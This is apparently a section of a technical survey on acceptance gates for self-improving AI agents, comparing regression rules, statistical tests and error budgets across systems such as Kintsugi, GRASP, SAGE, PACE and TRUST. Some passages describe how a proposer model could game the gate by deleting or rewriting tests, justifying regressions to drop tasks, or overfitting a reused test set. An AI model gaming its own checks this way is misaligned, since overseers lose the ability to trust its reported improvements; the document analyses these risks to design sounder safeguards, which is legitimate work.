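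It is reasonable to accept some edits that tie on task success, because an improvement in trajectory health may be worth having for its own sake. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three widely used harnesses for coding agents and found that swapping one for another usually changed about as many task outcomes as running the same harness again. However, the number of tokens used (the units of text that a model reads and writes) differed by up to three or four times on one model. A gate that tested only task success would have missed most of what these harnesses changed.

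It is less clear that accepting equal scores helps a stalled search. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes ten runs with identical settings in which a new program replaced the best one so far only if it scored strictly higher. Some runs improved steadily, while others stalled early at a low score. In the stalled runs, the new programs scored worse or gave invalid output, so accepting equal scores might not have helped.

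### When progress never becomes success

Kintsugi's robot tests include tool_hang, the task with the frame and the stand, for which Kintsugi had no reliable skill. *From Digital to Physical* (2026) describes tool_hang as the hardest task in its suite. In *OGPO* (2026), a policy trained on human demonstrations reached 50% success on the task in simulation before further training.

Kintsugi's proposer tried new ways of gripping and inserting the frame. Some brought the frame's tip close to the base, which made the predicate `frame_tip_close_to_base` true, but the rod never got between the walls of the stand, and the tool never hung on the frame. Other variants pushed the frame back out of position. No variant succeeded, and Cao and colleagues rejected the edits.

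Under the formal rule, the gate could have accepted some of these edits. Focused success was zero before and after, but Cao and colleagues list subgoal progress and distance to goal as possible health metrics. If they had declared the distance between tip and base as a health metric, an edit that reduced it would have passed as long as protected success did not fall.

They attribute the rejections to the environment still reporting failure. This is consistent with the formal rule if they had declared no health metric for these edits, because a tie could not then pass. They may instead have used a stricter rule for robots. Their description of the robot tests suggests a stricter rule, because under it a candidate that improves only an intermediate measure counts as progress but not as accepted policy knowledge.

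In both cases, success stayed at zero while another measure improved, so the gate cannot distinguish them. In ALFWorld, the executor could already carry out the missing schemas, so the whole policy worked once the last gap was filled. In tool_hang, however, the robot also lacked a skill that no edit to the rules could supply. Progress should count towards acceptance only when the system can complete the remaining steps, and the scores cannot show whether it can.

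For robots, rejecting such edits seems safer. Accepting them would have added rules for a task the robot could not finish, and later edits would have had to work around those rules. After a rejection, the next candidate has to start again from the old policy, but the failed attempts stay in Kintsugi's log for the proposer to use.

Designers can still measure partial progress without letting it replace success. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate for each robot task alongside a progress score from 0 to 100, which reaches 100 only if the robot meets every requirement. Repeating an action earns nothing unless it meets a new requirement. In one task, the robot carries a tray of loose balls, and the run fails if a ball leaves its circle, even if it rolls back. Such rules make the score harder to raise by accident, but a rising score doesn't guarantee that the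 robot will finish the task.

### Slower runs can pass

Some of Kintsugi's other rejections are also stricter than the formal rule. In the robot tests, Cao and colleagues rejected several recovery edits, some because they slowed runs that already succeeded. The formal rule rejects an edit for slowing runs only if focused success is unchanged and run length is the declared metric. If focused success rises, the runs can be slower, as with candidate A.

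The rule does not check trajectory health on the protected bank. Suppose the incumbent solves all 20 protected tasks in an average of 25 steps and the candidate solves them in an average of 45. The candidate passes this part of the test because it still solves all 20, but its runs now finish an average of only five steps below ALFWorld's 50-step limit. A later edit that added six steps to every run could push many of them over the limit. The gate would then reject that edit, although the earlier one caused most of the delay.

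One remedy is to protect a second measure, as *SkillProx* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does with partial credit. Its gate re-runs the same batch of tasks after each edit to a skill and rejects the edit if either the share of fully correct tasks or the average partial credit falls. It would therefore reject an edit that completes more tasks but lowers average partial credit by doing worse on the others, whereas Kintsugi would accept that edit.

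Such a rule would block some good repairs if it were applied strictly to run length. An agent that learns to check whether it is holding the right object before walking across the house may take one more step on every task. A small allowance for extra steps would let this repair through and still stop an edit that nearly doubled the length of every run. Zheng and colleagues use a similar allowance in a later stage that shortens the skill, where they let each edit reduce partial credit by up to two percentage points but allow no loss of fully correct tasks. An allowance for steps would have to limit the total added since an earlier version as well as the number added by each edit, because many small increases could add up.

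## Protecting behaviour that already works

A broad rule can fix the tasks that prompted it but break others that already worked. Cao and colleagues rejected several such edits in ALFWorld. One told the agent to always open containers, which could waste steps and, like the overbroad cabinet rule, make it try to open things that do not open. Another applied whenever the agent was holding an object, which interfered with tasks involving two objects or a lamp. In a lamp task, the agent must hold the object while it switches on the lamp, so it fails if a rule sends it away to put the object down.

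### How a protected bank grows

At the start of a run there may be nothing to protect. When GPT-5.5 built Kintsugi's ALFWorld policy from an empty one, the set of games to protect grew with each round of edits:

| Round | Behaviour added | Games won in that group | Games already won before the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Putting away one or two objects | 0 of 41, then 41 | 0 |
| 2 | Examining an object under a lamp | 0 of 18, then 18 | 41 |
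| 3 | Cleaning, heating or cooling an object first | 0 of 75, then 75 | 59 |

After every round, the agent still won all the games it had been winning before. But the bank covers only what the agent can already do. In the first round, a rule that interfered with lamp tasks could have passed, because the agent was not yet winning any lamp games. The conflict would have appeared a round later, when the proposer tried to repair those games and the older rule interfered.

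Kintsugi's verifier re-runs the tasks named in the edit record, which are closely related to the repair. It also tests the agent on whole families of tasks it solved earlier or on a wider set of new starting arrangements. This wider check matters because proposers are bad at predicting what their edits will break, as Lin and colleagues found.

In the robot simulations, Cao and colleagues compared a policy before and after an edit on a fixed set of starting arrangements, and used broader or fresh sets to look for regressions. One edit taught the robot to grip tall boxes from the side and raised its success with cereal boxes from three of five runs to all five. In the wider check on pick-and-place tasks, the robot succeeded in 29 of 30 runs.

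Test cases can also come from a system already in use. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for new versions of a marketing assistant. The test bank drew on the company's own use of the assistant, unusual cases found before release, and hostile queries that the developers wrote. When the gate held back or rejected a version, the failure could become a new test. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the bank grew from 59 scenarios to 133.

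### Three rules for what an edit may break

Designers who keep a bank of protected tasks have to decide how much regression to tolerate. Kintsugi's acceptance rule requires only that total success on the bank not fall, so an edit may break some tasks if gains on other tasks in the bank make up for the loss.

Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, count failures among tasks that the agent passed on an earlier run. Let $Q$ be the set of those tasks, and let $s_K(x)$ be 1 if policy $K$ solves task $x$ and 0 if it does not. The candidate $K'$ may not fail more of the set than the incumbent $K$ does:

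$$\sum_{x \in Q} \big(1 - s_{K'}(x)\big) \leq \sum_{x \in Q} \big(1 - s_K(x)\big).$$

The strictest rule protects each task separately. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*, use it in a system that edits an agent's harness, and they call it the "seesaw constraint", since an edit may not raise one task by lowering another. If $S$ is the set of tasks already solved, the rule is

$$s_{K'}(x) = 1 \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

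Suppose an edit breaks three tasks that the incumbent solves and repairs three that it fails. The verdict depends on the rule and on where the repaired tasks came from. In this invented example, the protected bank always has 20 tasks:

| The three repaired tasks | Total success | Failures among earlier passes | Each solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bank, never solved before | 17 before and after: admit | Rise from 0 to 3: reject | Three lost: reject |
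| In the bank, passed earlier but failed by the incumbent | 17 before and after: admit | 3 before and after: admit | Three lost: reject |
| Outside the bank | Falls from 20 to 17: reject | Rise from 0 to 3: reject | Three lost: reject |

"Admit" here means only that the edit passes the protection rule. Kintsugi would still require an improvement on the focused bank, and GRASP would require a net gain.

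The first two rules differ only if the bank contains tasks that the agent has never solved. Otherwise, total success falls exactly when the number of failures rises. Both rules can then miss an edit that breaks some tasks and fixes the same number of others. In the middle row, the score is 17 before and after the edit, although three tasks that used to pass now fail.

An edit can swap one failure for another only if the incumbent policy already fails some protected task. In Kintsugi's ALFWorld rounds, the incumbent won every game in the families it had already learned, so any loss would have lowered the total and all three rules would have agreed. A swap was possible in the robot tests. Success on an older set of arrangements stayed at four out of five after the accepted edit to the order of nuts and pegs, but that total does not show whether the same arrangement failed both times.

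A list of the affected tasks would settle this. Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, has the gate record which tasks went from pass to fail and which went from fail to pass. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the regression rate is

$$\frac{\text{tasks that went from pass to fail}}{\text{tasks the incumbent passed}}.$$

In the top row of the table, this rate is 3/17, or about 18%, even though the average has not changed. The gate also checks whether most of the repairs are of the kind the edit was meant to make. This is more informative than a total, but Zhang sets no universal limit on the rate, so somebody still has to decide how many regressions are too many.

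Protecting every task separately makes sense if each one represents something people rely on. If the tasks are interchangeable samples of one skill, this rule may block useful edits, and it becomes stricter as the agent solves more tasks. If an edit has a 1% chance of breaking any given solved task, independently of the others, the chance that it breaks none of $n$ solved tasks is $0.99^n$. That is about 66% for the 41 games that Kintsugi had won after its first round, and about 26% for all 134.

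Chen and colleagues found a way to keep some edits that the seesaw constraint would block. If an edit helps some tasks and breaks others, the system can save it as a separate version of the harness. It then sends each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, and tests later edits to a version only on the tasks that go to it. When the pool of versions is full, a new one replaces the weakest. The method depends on the system being able to tell which kind of task it faces.

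Even the seesaw constraint allows some deterioration, because Chen and colleagues count a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. A task that used to succeed every time and now succeeds half the time will often still count as solved. In one run, such small losses added up to a visible drop.

### GRASP's procedure step by step

Moll and colleagues tested GRASP mainly on agents that look up and update simulated patient records. The policy is a library of at most ten skills, short written instructions about when and how to do something. After each batch of 48 episodes, a language model sorts the failures by cause and proposes up to four edits. Each edit adds, changes or removes a skill, and a skill can be added to a full library only if another is removed.

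The gate tests the edits on up to 36 earlier episodes, which Moll and colleagues call a probe. The agent failed up to 18 of these and passed up to 18, with a spread of task types in each half. None comes from the batch that prompted the edits. The even split ensures that the gate can detect both repairs and damage. If the agent were passing 90% of its tasks, a random sample of 36 would include only three or four failures to repair.

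The agent may have passed or failed these episodes with an older version of the library, so the gate first runs the whole probe with the current version. $F_0$ is the number of earlier failures that now pass, and $R_0$ is the number of earlier passes that now fail. Without this run, the gate could attribute damage or repairs from a previous edit to a candidate. When scoring candidates, the gate excludes any episode that ended in an error during this run.

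Next, the gate runs each candidate $c$ on the same probe and obtains the matching counts $F(c)$ and $R(c)$. It can accept the candidate only if

$$\big(F(c) - F_0\big) - \big(R(c) - R_0\big) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R(c) \leq R_0.$$

The first condition requires more new repairs than new regressions. The second is the regression budget, which applies however many repairs there are. In the invented example below, the current library passes two of the earlier failures and fails three of the earlier passes, so $F_0 = 2$ and $R_0 = 3$.

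| Candidate | $F(c)$ | $R(c)$ | Net gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 5 | Meets both conditions |
| B | 10 | 4 | 7 | Over the regression budget |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | Meets both conditions |
| D | 2 | 3 | 0 | No net gain |

B has the highest net gain, but it doesn't qualify because it fails one more previously passing task than the current library does. C repairs no additional failures but qualifies because it restores a task that had stopped working. A also qualifies, and it is selected because its gain is larger than C's.

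Skill A still fails three tasks that the agent once passed, so the model gets one chance to revise it. Using the records of those failures, the model writes a narrower version, for example by adding an exception to the skill's trigger condition. The gate runs this version on the same probe and accepts it only if its net gain is strictly higher than A's and it stays within the budget. If the revision keeps all seven repairs and fails only one of the tasks that the agent once passed, its net gain is 7 and it replaces A. If it loses one repair and fixes one of the three failures, its net gain is still 5, and the gate applies the original A.

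The revision step cannot help B, because the gate allows revision only for candidates that have already met both conditions. This seems a missed opportunity, since B repairs more than any other candidate and exceeds the budget by only one task. A narrower trigger might have made it the best of the four.

GRASP also counts a failure double in the net gain if the agent issues a malformed command that the records system rejects. The failure counts only once towards the budget, because Moll and colleagues wanted to keep the budget easy to interpret. An edit that turns a wrong answer into a malformed command therefore stays within the budget but loses a point of net gain.

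In five runs with the open model gpt-oss-120b, an average of only 1.3 of the four candidates per batch stayed within the budget. The gate accepted an edit in 64% of batches. Removing the budget but keeping the net-gain condition lowered final accuracy by seven percentage points.

The probe is only a sample, however. If the agent had passed 30 of 48 earlier episodes, each of those 30 would have about a 60% chance of being among the 18 that the gate re-runs, so an edit that breaks a single task could easily pass the gate. Later probes would not undo the damage, because new candidates would only have to match the damaged library. Kintsugi avoids this in ALFWorld by re-running every game, which is practical when there are only 134.

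### Requirements that better performance cannot buy off

Task success leaves out much of what people need from an agent. Maiorano's gate for the marketing assistant measures five things separately, each with its own threshold:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant keeps track of the context | At least 90% |
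| Response time that 95% of answers stay within | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers needing outside evidence that cite it | At least 80% |

A version has to meet all five targets to go ahead, so a high task completion rate cannot make up for a poor safety score. The gate rejects the version if any measure falls below a critical line, such as 70% of its target. If the version misses a target but no measure falls below its critical line, the gate holds it for engineers to examine.

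Using separate measures affected which versions the gate accepted. Over 38 evaluation runs, it rejected two versions, both because they cited too little evidence. When Maiorano removed the evidence measure and applied only the other four, both versions passed.

A fixed threshold can let regressions through. If the threshold is 95% and the current version passes all 40 safety tests, a new version that passes 38 still meets the threshold, despite failing two tests that used to pass. Comparing the two versions would reveal the regression, but a comparison alone would allow the new version to fail any safety test that the current version already fails. For a requirement that must never be broken, such as keeping one customer's data from another, the new version should have to pass every test, including any that the current version fails.

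Such tests also need a separate bank. If they share one with other tests and the acceptance rule considers only total success, a candidate that starts revealing customers' data could keep the same score by learning to complete an unrelated task. Giving safety failures extra weight would only increase the number of repairs needed to offset each one. GRASP's double weight suits malformed commands, where some trade-off is tolerable, but it would protect privacy poorly.

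Tests can also miss risks that nobody anticipated, so Chen and colleagues' gate can require a person to approve edits above a chosen level of risk. They did not use this option in their experiments.

### Outdated tests and who may change them

A protected bank preserves whatever behaviour its tests require, even when that behaviour is no longer right. Suppose a shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, but the bank contains a request made on day 45 with a refusal as the expected response. An edit that brings the agent up to date will fail this test. Under the seesaw constraint, that one failure blocks the edit, however well it does elsewhere. A rule based on total success might accept the edit if it also repaired another protected task, but the outdated test would stay in the bank and count against later versions.

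The remedy is to correct the test and rerun the incumbent before judging the edit. The incumbent now fails the day-45 request, so the request no longer represents working behaviour and belongs in the focused bank as a fault for the edit to repair. Once an accepted edit handles the request correctly, it can return to the protected bank with its new expectation.

Tests that record how the agent used to work go out of date faster than tests of the result. If a household test stored the exact commands the incumbent used, a candidate that found a shorter route would fail it. Kintsugi avoids this by using the game's own check of whether the agent has completed the task. Maiorano also warns that old scenarios in a test bank may not cover what the system has since learned to do, and that scenarios written to match answers already known to be good can hide real regressions.

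The proposer should not be able to make these corrections itself. A model that could delete a test or rewrite the expected answer could get almost any edit accepted. It could do this without intending to deceive, because it might mistakenly conclude that the test was wrong, just as it might misdiagnose a failure. Kintsugi's proposer names some of the protected tasks itself. If those were the only ones, it could propose a rule that always opens containers and list only tasks with cabinets, leaving out tasks with tables that the rule could break. Letting the proposer add tests to a standing bank, but not remove any, makes use of its knowledge of the edit without letting it weaken the existing checks.

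When a regression is found after an edit has taken effect, HarnessX instructs the proposer either to address each affected task or to explain in writing why the loss is acceptable. A second model role, the Critic, must reject the whole round of new edits if the proposer has done neither. A written explanation could help a person spot an outdated test. But if an explanation were enough to remove the task from the bank, the proposer could bypass the gate by justifying the regression.

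Whoever is responsible for the agent's behaviour should decide whether to change what counts as correct. In the returns example, that is the person who set the 60-day period, or someone acting for them. It is safest to record the correction separately from the edit that prompted it, because otherwise a reviewer who sees a candidate pass every test cannot tell whether the agent improved or the tests became easier.

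## Noisy results and tests used many times

Even with the right tests, a gate can wrongly accept or reject an edit, because the same policy may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Kintsugi's acceptance rule is deterministic, so the same scores always lead to the same decision, but the scores may differ on a second run, depending on what produces them.

In ALFWorld, Kintsugi's fixed executor makes the same moves whenever the game responds in the same way, so one run per game is enough. Cao and colleagues still report means and standard deviations over five seeded runs. Results can still vary with a fixed executor, because a simulator may place objects differently and a proposer may write different edits. When a language model reads the rules and chooses the actions, every score is a sample, even if the policy has not changed.

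### How much an unchanged agent varies

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real software projects. They combined three models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

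Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model should always pick the most likely token, did not make the runs identical. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on which requests a server processes together, can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. The first run looked in a single file and inserted new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

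The median standard deviation in these experiments was 1.5 points with 500 tasks, but a gate usually has far fewer. If chance affects each task independently, the score on a bank of 20 similar tasks would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and the measured difference between two policies would typically be off by about two tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, even with all 500 tasks, each agent must be run about nine times for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 times for a 1-point improvement.

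Suppose a worthless edit changes ten outcomes at random, each equally likely to turn a failure into a success or the reverse. It beats the incumbent if at least six of the ten changes are successes, which happens with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{10}{5}}{2^{10}}\right) = \frac{386}{1024} \approx 0.38.$$

A gate that accepts any higher score would accept this edit more than a third of the time.

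Noise also creates false regressions. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. It solved about 37% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and for these a single run cannot establish whether the agent already solves the task. If an agent completes each of 20 protected tasks 95% of the time, it completes all 20 on only 36% of runs. A rule that rejects an edit whenever any protected task fails would then reject most harmless edits.

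### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among several candidates makes the error worse. Suppose ten edits are equally good and the gate measures each on a bank where noise gives the scores a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 11.5 points above that edit's true performance, because the gate selects the score with the largest upward error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even when the individual scores are unbiased.

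In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) designed a gate to deal with both this bias and hidden regressions. They modified SkillOpt, an existing system in which a language model edits a written skill document. SkillOpt keeps an edit whenever it raises the total score on a validation set. SAGE keeps the proposer but replaces that rule with a test on individual tasks.

The gate runs the incumbent policy and the candidate policy on the same tasks. This pairing removes the variation that would arise if one policy happened to receive easier tasks. The gate counts the tasks that only the candidate solves as wins, $w$, and the tasks that only the incumbent solves as losses, $\ell$. It ignores tasks that both solve or both fail, because they don't show which policy is better.

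The next step is to decide how many wins a loss cancels. With a loss weight $\lambda \geq 1$, the weighted gain is

$$\Delta_\lambda = w - \lambda \ell,$$

and it must be positive. If $\lambda = 2$, for instance, an edit breaks even when it wins two of every three tasks whose outcome changes. In general, the break-even share of wins is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

SAGE then asks how easily an edit that only breaks even could have produced a record this good. The answer is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

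$$p = \Pr\left[\text{Bin}\left(w + \ell,\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right) \geq w\right].$$

The gate requires $p$ to be below a chosen level, such as 5%. With $\lambda = 1$, $p$ is the probability that a fair coin gives at least $w$ heads in $w + \ell$ tosses. For eight wins and no losses, $p$ is $1/256$, or about 0.004. For five wins and three losses, it is $93/256$, or about 0.36, so a worthless edit would often do at least this well.

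| Wins and losses | Net wins | $p$ with equal weights | $p$ with losses counting double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| 14 and 6 | 8 | 0.058 | 0.479 |
| 9 and 1 | 8 | 0.011 | 0.104 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 0.363 | 0.741 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.444 |

The first three records raise the total score by the same amount, so SkillOpt's rule would treat them alike. At the 5% level, SAGE would reject an edit with 14 wins and six losses even if wins and losses had equal weight, and it would reject one with nine wins and one loss if losses counted double.

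The last requirement is a cap, $\tau$, on the regression rate $\ell/n_S$, where $n_S$ is the number of tasks the incumbent solves. The cap matters when there is plenty of evidence, because an edit can then pass the binomial test despite many losses. With equal weights, an edit with 40 wins and 10 losses passes easily, but if the incumbent solved 60 tasks, the edit has broken a sixth of them.

The last row of the table matches Kintsugi's edit for gripping tall boxes, which raised success with cereal boxes from three of five runs to all five. Two wins without a loss would happen a quarter of the time by chance. No record with fewer than five wins can reach the 5% level, so a bank of five tasks can support an edit only if the incumbent failed all of them. The grip edit may still be good, because the test uses only the counts, and a trace that shows why the old grip failed is also evidence. If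 the simulator is deterministic, the two new successes will recur in the same two arrangements. The edit's effect in untried arrangements is uncertain, which is why Cao and colleagues' wider check of 30 runs matters.

### What SAGE changed in practice

Wang, Xia and colleagues compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four models, giving each gate the same number of proposed edits and the same token budget. SAGE lowered the regression rate of accepted edits in 19 of the 20 combinations and matched SkillOpt's rule in the other. The results for the model DeepSeek-V4 were as follows:

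| Benchmark | Regression rate, SkillOpt's rule | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, SkillOpt's rule | Final score, paired comparison only | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 36.5% | 0.0% | 34.15 | 46.58 | 48.78 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0.0% | 47.56 | 50.97 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA (factual questions) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 82.44 | 84.15 |
| OfficeQA (questions on documents) | 42.8% | 0.0% | 32.93 | 40.48 | 45.12 |
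| ALFWorld | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 69.92 | 72.92 |

The final scores are more informative than the regression results. A gate that caps regressions will accept fewer of them by design, but the final scores come from a test set that neither the proposer nor the gate used. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations and averaged 8.73 points more than SkillOpt's rule. The paired comparison contributed 6.20 of those points and the binomial test the other 2.53.

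Pairing alone does not explain the 6.20 points. Wang, Xia and colleagues show that, with equal weights and no cap on losses, requiring more wins than losses is the same as requiring a higher total score. The paired record helps because it lets the gate weight losses more heavily and cap them. Most of SAGE's advantage therefore came from treating regressions more strictly, and a smaller part from checking whether the evidence was strong enough.

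### Why one test per edit is not enough

SAGE limits the chance of error in a single comparison. A long run contains many comparisons. If a proposer submits 50 independent, worthless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. For a 5% limit over 50 tests, each test would use a level of 0.1%. This requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but a self-improving agent may run with no planned end.

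The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues offer as an empirical substitute for Schmidhuber's proofs, uses an error budget that works for any number of tests. Let $\delta$ be the permitted chance of ever accepting an edit that brings no improvement. One way to set the level of the $k$th test is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the intermediate terms cancel when the levels are added, and the total never exceeds $\delta$. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the chances for the individual tests, whether or not the tests are independent, so it never exceeds $\delta$ either.

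With $\delta$ at 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the tenth about 0.045% and the fiftieth about 0.002%. Under the binomial test with equal weights, an edit with no losses needs six wins to pass the first test, 12 for the tenth and 16 for the fiftieth. The number of wins needed rises slowly because each additional win halves the probability of getting such a record by chance.

The guarantee requires the gate to fix the candidate, the scoring rule and the significance level before using any confirmation data. The test on those data must be valid however the proposer arrived at the candidate. Rejected edits also use up their share of the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The proposer must not be able to change the evaluator or the budget records. Even then, the guarantee covers only the declared performance measure, and it does not ensure that the agent will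 find any improvements.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small numerical problem. A program had to estimate 36 integrals, and each edit changed how finely it divided the range of integration. In one version, a gate that accepted any edit with a positive result on eight sampled tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none. Its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the other gate, but it used about 8.9 times as many paired evaluations.

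However, a gate that tested every edit at 5% also made no false acceptances in this experiment and used slightly fewer resources. In a set of synthetic runs, the budget did reduce the share with any false acceptance, from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of edits that had no effect, and the runs with a budget ended with lower performance. The case for a budget is therefore strongest when an unnecessary change is itself a burden, for instance because people have to review it.

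One run applied the procedure to a real learning system, an image classifier. The proposer trained several versions, chose the best on development images and submitted it for confirmation on 25,000 paired draws from a separate pool. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, and the gate accepted it. The second, trained from the first, had gained 0.43 points on the development images. It had 401 wins and 405 losses on the confirmation draws, so the gate kept the first. On a third set of images, used in neither decision, the second candidate was only 0.04 points better than the first.

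### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

The binomial test assumes that the number of tasks does not depend on the results. If a gate checks $p$ after every task and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, a worthless edit has many chances to pass by chance. But stopping early would save a lot of testing when an edit is obviously good.

Shawn (2026), in *PACE: Anytime-Valid Acceptance Tests for Self-Evolving Agents*, solves this by treating the test as a series of bets. Ling and colleagues' PACE is a different system. The gate starts with a notional wealth of 1 and stakes half its wealth on each task where the two policies' outcomes differ. A win for the edited policy multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE accepts the edit if the wealth reaches 20.

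If the edit is worthless, wins and losses are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the gate's wealth does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair and unfavourable games, then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For example, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. Because this limit covers every moment of the game, the gate can stop at any time and the test remains valid. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

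Eight straight wins bring the wealth to 25.6, enough for acceptance. After five wins and three losses, it is 0.95, slightly less than at the start. A fixed-size binomial test would accept a change with five wins and no losses, but PACE needs eight straight wins because it lets users look at the results at any time.

Shawn tested PACE on small language models that solve school mathematics problems while another model edits their prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. A gate that accepted any edit with a higher score on the same 40 questions accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of these brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the other gate on the one model for which Shawn reports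 both counts.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. The simple gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false improvements, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run and left accuracy almost unchanged. A paired test on a fixed number of questions did the same, so the protection came mainly from requiring evidence of improvement. Stopping early reduced the number of questions needed.

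PACE's 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate separately, so over 50 worthless candidates it would permit an average of 2.5 false acceptances. Shawn argues that stricter control over the whole run makes a gate too conservative, and reports that a gate with such control missed the one real improvement.

### Limiting the share of bad edits

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, take a middle course between limiting the error for each edit and trying to rule out any error in the whole run. They limit the expected share of accepted edits that are unacceptably bad, which they call the false evolution rate, so one bad edit among 20 good ones matters less than one bad edit that is the only one accepted. Their gate, TRUST, also allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so an edit counts as bad only if it lowers true performance by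 at least that much.

TRUST combines the bets of PACE with an error budget whose levels can rise. Let $B_t$ be the budget left before round $t$, $\rho_t$ the fraction to spend in that round and $R_{t-1}$ the number of edits accepted so far. Apart from an upper limit, the level is

$$\alpha_t = \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1} + 1),$$

and the round uses up $\rho_t B_t$ of the budget. With a budget of 30% spread evenly over 30 rounds, each round uses one percentage point. The first edit faces a level of 1%. After four acceptances the level is 5%, because one more mistake would now be a smaller share of the total. The Statistical Gödel Machine's levels, by contrast, fall with every test.

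A language model may adjust how much of the overall budget each round uses after reading the proposed edit and the history. If it judges badly, a good edit may face too strict a test, but the overall limit still holds because the model cannot increase the budget.

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on three benchmarks with two models, running each combination five times for 30 rounds per run. The averages below show the final gain on held-out tasks, the share of accepted edits that brought no improvement, and the largest fall from an earlier peak.

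| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted edits with no improvement | Largest fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
| Shawn's PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three edits across all its runs, and the other accepted none. The small test set and the strict budget both contributed to this poor result. The Hoeffding test assumes only that each paired difference lies between −1 and 1. With 200 tasks and a significance level of 2.5%, it requires a measured gain of about 19 points to accept an edit.

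The simplest gate did surprisingly well, even though nearly half of the edits it accepted brought no improvement. Its average final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's, and it finished first in two of the six settings. In these experiments, a few large improvements outweighed many small mistakes. But performance also fell by about five points at times, which would matter to anyone who uses the agent between updates.

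TRUST's formal guarantee is also weaker than its measured results. Gao and colleagues set the tolerance to ten points and the budget to 30%. The guarantee therefore allows up to 30% of accepted edits, on average, to lose at least ten points, and it doesn't limit how many lose nine. An agent could become much worse through a series of tolerated losses, although this did not happen in any recorded run.

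### When the proposer learns from the verdicts

Error budgets account for the number of tests, but they alone do not deal with a proposer that adapts to the test set. Suppose an agent guesses the answers to a bank of 100 yes-or-no questions. The proposer suggests rules based on accidental details, such as answering "yes" whenever a question mentions a ferry, and sees how each rule changes the score. Each rule affects too few questions to pass a significance test on its own, but the proposer can collect 20 rules that each gained a point and submit them as a single edit. With 20 wins and no losses, $p$ is about one in a million, even though the agent still only guesses on new questions.

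The arithmetic is correct, but the proposer chose the edit using the same questions now used as evidence for it. Any method that keeps what worked on a fixed set of questions will gradually fit the peculiarities of that set, even without any intent to cheat.

Using new tasks for each confirmation would solve the problem, but they are often expensive. Wu and colleagues instead draw a fresh random sample from a fixed pool after the candidate is final. The test is then a valid measure of performance on that pool, even if some items have appeared before. A policy that had memorised the pool would also pass, so the result does not extend to tasks outside it.

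TRUST instead requires stronger evidence when a task has appeared in earlier tests. The size of the correction, $\beta$, represents how much reuse may have inflated the results. In one setting, 23.3% of accepted edits made no improvement without the correction, compared with 0% at $\beta = 0.03$. The guarantee assumes $\beta$ is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from data.

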